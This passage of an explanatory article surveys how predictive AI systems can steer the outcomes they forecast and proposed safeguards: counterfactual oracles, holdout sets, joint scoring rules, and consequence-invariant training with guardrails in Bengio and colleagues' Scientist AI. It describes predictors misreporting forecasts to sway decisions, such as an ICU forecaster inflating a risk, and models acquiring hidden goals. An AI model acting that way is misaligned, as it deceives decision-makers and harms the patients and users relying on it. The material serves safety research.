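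The fourth assumption is the main point of dispute. Fitting a model to recorded outcomes doesn't reward it for choosing answers that make people more predictable, but policy gradients and selection by live results can reward this. A model trained only on recorded outcomes would have to learn to do this through generalisation, and researchers disagree about whether that is likely, for the reasons given in the fourth section. The case for extreme steering is purely theoretical, whereas there is field evidence of recommenders' effects on their users.

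## How can a predictor be kept from steering its data?

A safeguard can weaken a predictor's influence on the world or stop training from rewarding that influence. Stop-gradients and context swapping, from earlier sections, do the second, and special scoring rules for two outcomes shrink the reward for influence. Most of the proposals in this section also target the reward, so people's reactions to the predictions can still shift the data.

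### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that does nothing except answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle", which can earn a score only when nobody reads its answer:

1. The oracle gives an answer, o, to a question about some future quantity, F.
2. With a small probability, a random device hides the answer. This event is an erasure.
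3. After an erasure, an automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
4. Without an erasure, the oracle scores zero and its episode ends. Only then do people read the answer.

The oracle's reward for answer o is I × S(F, o), where F is the outcome, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. Only unread answers count, and they can't affect F through readers. Because S is proper, the best answer is E[F | erasure], the expected value of F when nobody has seen the answer. This assumes that the oracle can't otherwise affect the outcome or the automated scorer, and that its objective counts only the current question.

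In the concert example, suppose that 66% of concerts sell out when fans see no forecast. The oracle reports 66%, not the honest 70% or the best-scoring 76.7%. Once fans read the forecast, the chance of a sell-out rises to 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.66, or 69.2%. The forecast still affects sales, even though the design gives the oracle no reward for that effect.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody read the forecast, a company earned a fixed profit between 0 and 25. If investors read it, the profit became 70% of that fixed profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from erasures, the cases where nobody read the forecast. Its error on those cases fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. For a company that would earn 6 without a forecast, it learned to predict 6, and publishing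 that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate, and repeated retraining on published outcomes would have led the network to predict 10.5.

These forecasts describe what would happen if nobody read them, but people usually do. How much this matters depends on what the forecast is for. In the Covid example from the third section, the oracle would forecast that an outbreak was certain, policy-makers would impose distancing, and no outbreak would follow. The forecast would be useful as a warning, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to cancel a trip. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true.

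### How many answers to hide

Each hidden answer provides a training example but leaves someone without a forecast. Suppose the forecaster covers 1,000 similar concerts and estimates the sell-out rate only from those whose answers were hidden.

| Share of answers hidden | Training examples | Typical error in the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 15 percentage points |
| 10% | 100 | 4.7 points |
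| 50% | 500 | 2.1 points |

The best-scoring forecast, 76.7%, overstates the true chance by 5.3 points. Hiding some of the forecaster's answers prevents this misreport, but if only 1% are hidden, the error from having so little data is almost three times as large.

The best number to hide depends on what a hidden answer costs. Let N be the number of questions, n the number hidden, v the variance of a single outcome, and h the cost of hiding one answer, in units of squared error. The total cost is

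nh + (N − n)v/n,

which is lowest at n = √(Nv/h). Suppose that hiding an answer is as bad as publishing one that is off by ten points, so that h is 0.01. The forecaster should then hide about 470 of 10,000 answers, or 4.7%, but only about 4,700 of a million, or 0.47%. The safeguard is therefore relatively cheap for a system that answers many similar questions and expensive for one that answers a few unusual ones.

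Hospitals face the same trade-off when they update a risk score that already guides treatment. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes setting aside a group of patients whose doctors don't use the score. A larger group makes the next score more accurate but leaves more patients without a score to guide their treatment. The paper gives conditions under which a best size exists and can be found, and estimates it for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

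Keeping some people away from the predictor protects the data better than occasionally hiding its answers. Suppose the news page from the second section ignores the predictor on a random 1% of days and lets an editor choose the top story. By day 100, the reader still clicks politics about 84% of the time on those days, because ignoring the predictor removes only that day's influence, not the effect of the page's earlier choices on the reader's tastes. Data from readers who have never used the page would not have this problem, unless other readers' new tastes spread to them.

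Because of this carry-over, the method of updating also matters. The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains the design as ordinary supervised learning that continues during use, with randomly chosen training cases. A commenter on the post imagines an algorithm that scrambles a model's parameters whenever the model fails an episode and otherwise leaves them alone. Eventually, this algorithm should produce a model that succeeds in every later episode, if one exists. Such a model might succeed because its published answers have made later questions easier. Gradient descent on a single episode's loss doesn't reward making later questions easier, so counterfactual oracles need the same protection from outer loops as other myopic learners.

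Erasure can also fail when there are several oracles. If users respond to an erased answer by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle has to forecast a world in which people have read the second one's answer. If two companies each erased 1% of their answers independently, both would erase the answer to only one shared question in 10,000. To avoid this, they would have to erase their answers to the same questions.

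The method doesn't suit some questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a treatment will work is informative only if someone still tests the treatment after an erasure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning. No real user then goes without an answer, but the forecast's accuracy depends on how well the model represents a world where nobody reads the forecast.

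Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits the oracle's influence by letting it choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. People read its answer before it is scored, so the reward for influence remains. The list would rule out the long persuasive messages discussed in the previous section, but not a harmful forecast of a bank run, which needs only one number. Splitting a question between oracles weakens the limit, because two oracles with 32 possible answers each can produce 1,024 combinations, some of which may be dangerous. Users should therefore score the first answer before they ask for the second.

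### Measuring the influence

Engineers can also try to measure how predictions affect outcomes. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, recommend recording each prediction, ŷ, alongside a person's features, x, and outcome, Y. A second model then learns to predict the outcome from both. Its target is

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

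the expected outcome for a person with features x if someone set the prediction to ŷ. With this function, a lender could estimate how borrowers would respond to a new scoring model before deploying it.

Recording the predictions isn't enough by itself. Suppose x measures an applicant's debts, the expected loss on a loan is 0.5x + 0.2ŷ, and the bank's current model always predicts ŷ = x. The data then show losses of 0.7x, which is also what they would show if predictions had no effect and debts alone caused losses of 0.7x. The two explanations disagree about a new model that predicts ŷ = 0.5x. The first implies losses of 0.6x, and the second 0.7x. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that data from a deterministic model can't settle the question without further assumptions. They give three conditions under which it can be settled:

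- The deployed predictions contain randomness. Applicants with the same features then receive different predictions, and differences in their outcomes reveal the effect. This works only for predictions that the old model could have given to such applicants.
- The deployed model is more complicated than the direct link between features and outcomes. If the bank predicts ŷ = x + x² but debts affect losses only in a straight line, the losses are 0.7x + 0.2x², and the curved part must come from the predictions. The effect of a prediction must also be proportional to its size and simply add to the effect of the features.
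- The model gives only a few distinct outputs, such as high or low risk. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are almost alike, so a jump in losses there shows the effect of the label. To apply the result to applicants far from the cut-off, the bank has to assume that the label affects everyone equally.

All three results assume that predictions leave the mix of applicants and their features unchanged, and that each prediction affects only the person it concerns. Customers who adjust their payment patterns to suit the model violate the first assumption. In simulations based on census data, using the recorded prediction as an input made forecasts robust to a change of model when one of the three conditions held, but made forecasts under the new model worse when none did. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore advise using the method for small changes to a deployed model.

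Randomisation requires the weakest assumptions but has the most visible drawback, since some borrowers get the wrong rate. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues think regulation prevents lenders from randomising, although the Mexican bank in the first section did assign interest rates at random.

Measuring a predictor's influence on its data does not remove that influence or the reward for it. As the fourth section noted, a forecaster can use the measurement either to avoid steering or to steer.

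### Making predictors compete

When a forecast affects an outcome only by changing someone's decision, the decision-maker can ask for a separate forecast for each option. But, as the third section explained, the predictor can then gain by misreporting to influence the choice. *Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of an intensive-care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it.

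A single forecast has the same problem here as in the Covid example. Retraining keeps moving the forecast back and forth across the threshold, while a predictor that maximises its score reports exactly 70%. That forecast doesn't trigger extra care, so 90% of these patients die.

Suppose the unit instead asks for the risk under each option and chooses the option with the lower risk. Accurate forecasts of 90% without extra care and 20% with it lead the unit to give extra care, and the expected squared error is 0.16. If the predictor forecasts a 95% risk with extra care, the unit withholds the extra care, and the expected squared error falls to 0.09.

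The paper's remedy is to have at least two predictors and score each one relative to the others. If the decision-maker chooses action a, predictor i receives

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ,ₐ, qₐ) − the average of s(pⱼ,ₐ, qₐ) over the other predictors j.

Here s is an ordinary proper scoring rule, pᵢ,ₐ is predictor i's forecast for action a, and qₐ is the true distribution of outcomes after that action. The scores always add up to zero. With two predictors and squared error, the first predictor's score is

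(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

The uncertainty term, q(1 − q), cancels out because it is the same for both predictors, so neither gains from a decision that makes the outcome easier to predict.

The decision-maker also needs a rule for handling disagreement between predictors. In the paper's main version, the unit takes the most favourable forecast for each option and then chooses the better option. Suppose both predictors claim a 95% risk with extra care. They tie, so both score zero. If one switches to the honest 20%, the unit gives extra care, and the honest predictor beats the other by 0.75², or about 0.56. The joint lie is therefore not an equilibrium, because a predictor can gain by changing only its own report.

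The main theorem shows that honest reporting by all predictors is an equilibrium, and that the decision-maker chooses the best action in every equilibrium. Predictors strictly prefer to be honest about the chosen action but may have no reason to be accurate about the others. If the decision-maker sometimes picks at random among acceptable actions, predictors strictly prefer to be honest about those too. A second theorem shows that, among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can provide the main guarantee. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to provide the same incentive by accident.

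These results assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities and that a forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of action. The second assumption may not hold for a broad option such as "extra care", because a predictor might still influence which treatment doctors use. More specific options reduce this influence, and the paper shows that the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options. For example, repeated halving finds the best of 1,000 options in about ten comparisons.

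The experimental evidence comes from a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which training deliberately rewarded predictors for influencing the decision. Without joint scoring, predictors became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the full set of actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With joint scoring, accuracy and results both kept improving. A model can also compete against itself. Competing against an exact copy had almost the same effect on training as cutting the gradient through the decision. Using two slightly different predictions from the same model was better at removing steering that the model had already learned.

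Joint scoring removes the reward for influencing the decision. The influence remains, because the hospital wants the forecasts to guide treatment.

### Consequence-invariant training

Bengio and colleagues extend the restriction from the scoring rule to the whole training process. Their design, Scientist AI, centres on a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Training moves its estimates towards a Bayesian posterior, which is the result of updating initial assumptions (the prior) on a fixed dataset. The dataset records most text as a particular source's statement, so that the predictor doesn't learn to treat every claim as fact or to imitate the people who made it.

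The informal requirement is that the training objective, the update rule and the choice of checkpoint must not favour or penalise a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or desired. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences.

The formal requirement uses rearrangements of possible futures. Let σ be a rearrangement that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, and let σQ be the predictor Q with its answers rearranged to match. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

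J(σQ) = J(Q) and ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁),

where J is the training objective and ν gives the probability that an update turns one predictor into another. Suppose that a rise and a fall in some price are interchangeable under the prior, so that σ can swap them. A training rule that gave credit for causing rises would favour different predictors after the swap, so it would fail the test.

To illustrate what this property would mean for a finished predictor, Bengio and colleagues use a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up equals the published forecast as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor that is invariant under swapping up and down must treat +3 and −3 as mirror images. If it forecasts a 60% chance of moving up from +3, it must forecast a 40% chance from −3. It therefore can't steer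 the number towards +10 from both sides of zero.

As they acknowledge, it could still steer the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The mirror condition alone would also allow forecasts of 75% above zero and 25% below it, which have a lower expected loss than even odds. The mirror condition therefore prevents a preference for up over down, but not a preference for predictable movement. Preventing that requires training on fixed data, which does not reward a predictor for making the future more predictable.

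This is why the requirement forbids choosing checkpoints by their error after deployment. That method can favor a checkpoint because it changed its readers, as with the two page layouts in the fifth section. Engineers have to compare checkpoints on fixed data instead, which may go out of date, and they lose their most direct test of how well a predictor works in practice.

Consequence-invariant training also rules out reinforcement learning based on the effects of a model's answers, which developers of current assistants use widely. Consequence-invariant training removes the reward for influencing the data within a training run, but the predictor's answers can still influence the data.

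### Choosing among answers that would come true

The predictor in this design doesn't have to ignore its own effects. It answers questions of the form "what would the probability be if the system released the answer q?", so a separate program, the scaffold, can look for a q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(released answer = q)).

In the bank-run example from the fourth section, 10%, 60% and 90% all satisfy this condition. The scaffold, not the predictor, chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm, which would favour 10%.

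*Underspecification of Oracle AI* objects to choosing the answer that is better for humanity, because designers would then have to specify what is better, a problem that oracles were supposed to avoid. It prefers a consequence-blind oracle, which treats the rest of the world as constant and so has only one valid answer. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) suggests another neutral rule, which picks the answer that commits least about the future. In the bank example, that would presumably be 60%, the answer closest to even odds, and six banks in ten would suffer a run. An explicit preference for fewer bank runs seems better than neutrality here, provided that people can inspect and change it.

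If no answer satisfies the condition, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest. In the Covid example, a forecast of 50% makes an outbreak certain and misses by 50 points, while a forecast of 51% prevents the outbreak and misses by 51. The scaffold would therefore release the forecast that lets the outbreak happen, unless its criteria also account for harm.

A guardrail can use the predictor to estimate how much an answer would raise the odds of a harmful event compared with giving no answer, and withhold the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. This reduces the predictor's influence but also withholds some useful answers. It wouldn't stop the 50% forecast, because the outbreak would also happen if the system gave no answer.

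The whole approach depends on accurate answers to the "what if" questions, and Fornasiere and colleagues call getting them an open problem. It is difficult because, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues pointed out, past data don't show what would have happened if a system had given other answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small, deliberate cases in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset.

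### What the safety theorem proves

Consequence-invariance removes one reason for a predictor to develop hidden goals, but a training process might produce a dangerous predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harmful event by more than an allowed amount. They prove that, at every step of training,

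probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

When randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their loss, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

| Statement | Status |
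|---|---|
| The ideal posterior is consequence-invariant. | Proved |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. | Proved, if a finite C exists |
| R is very small. | Supported by an informal argument |
| C is small, because training has no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. | Supported by an informal argument |
| The guardrail would be good enough if the predictor matched the posterior. | Assumed |
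| The actual training process meets the formal requirement. | Required of the design, but hard to test |

The inequality is easy to prove, but the safety case depends on the sizes of R and C, which nobody can calculate directly. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that could cause severe harm only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

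Bengio and colleagues use this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. A neural network's errors often have a common cause. If one misunderstanding of manipulation led the guardrail to approve all 10,000 messages, the chance of all 10,000 approvals would be the chance of that misunderstanding, perhaps 1%. They accept that such a systematic error would be dangerous, but argue that it would be rare and that training would not favour it.

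They also propose testing the claim by searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute a small R, but finding none would not confirm it. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions between several predictors.

### A goal that training never rewarded

The main objection to all these designs is that a model could acquire a goal that its training never rewarded. The argument for this in *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, described in the fourth section, already covers the case of a fixed dataset, so removing the reward for influence doesn't answer the objection.

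Counterfactual oracles offer one protection that ordinary retraining lacks. In the bank-run example, retraining on the outcomes can't correct a model that forecasts 90% rather than 10%. But when nobody reads the forecast, it can't affect the rate of runs. If that rate is 10%, a forecast of 90% scores badly in every hidden case, and training lowers the forecast. The protection fails if the model can predict which answers will be hidden, or if its behaviour changes after training stops.

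Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor with a hidden goal would have to make consistent errors about harm across many related questions, which would tend to raise its loss. Their design also includes a component that proposes explanations in plain language, and the predictor must estimate how probable each one is. A hidden goal might appear in those explanations or make them inconsistent. They concede that some of a model's beliefs might never appear in words, so inspecting the explanations can't rule out a hidden goal.

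### People still act on the answers

A predictor without any hidden goal can still shift its data. *The Case for Scientist AI*, written by the system's developer, LawZero, says that the training produces "neither sycophant nor schemer", but not a saint either. The predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle, but it doesn't care about the principle. Any concern for the effects of its answers has to come from the guardrail and the predictor's users.

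Gradual effects are particularly hard for a guardrail to catch. If a consequence-invariant predictor ranks the stories on the news page, the reader's interest in politics still rises from 55% to 84% over 100 days. A guardrail would check for such a change only if its designers had listed it as a harm. Even then, each day's ranking raises that interest by at most half a percentage point, which could be too little to reach the threshold. Bengio and colleagues recognise that many individually acceptable answers can add up to a large effect, and suggest a total risk budget for a deployment. To apply one here, the system would have to track how much its earlier rankings had changed the reader.
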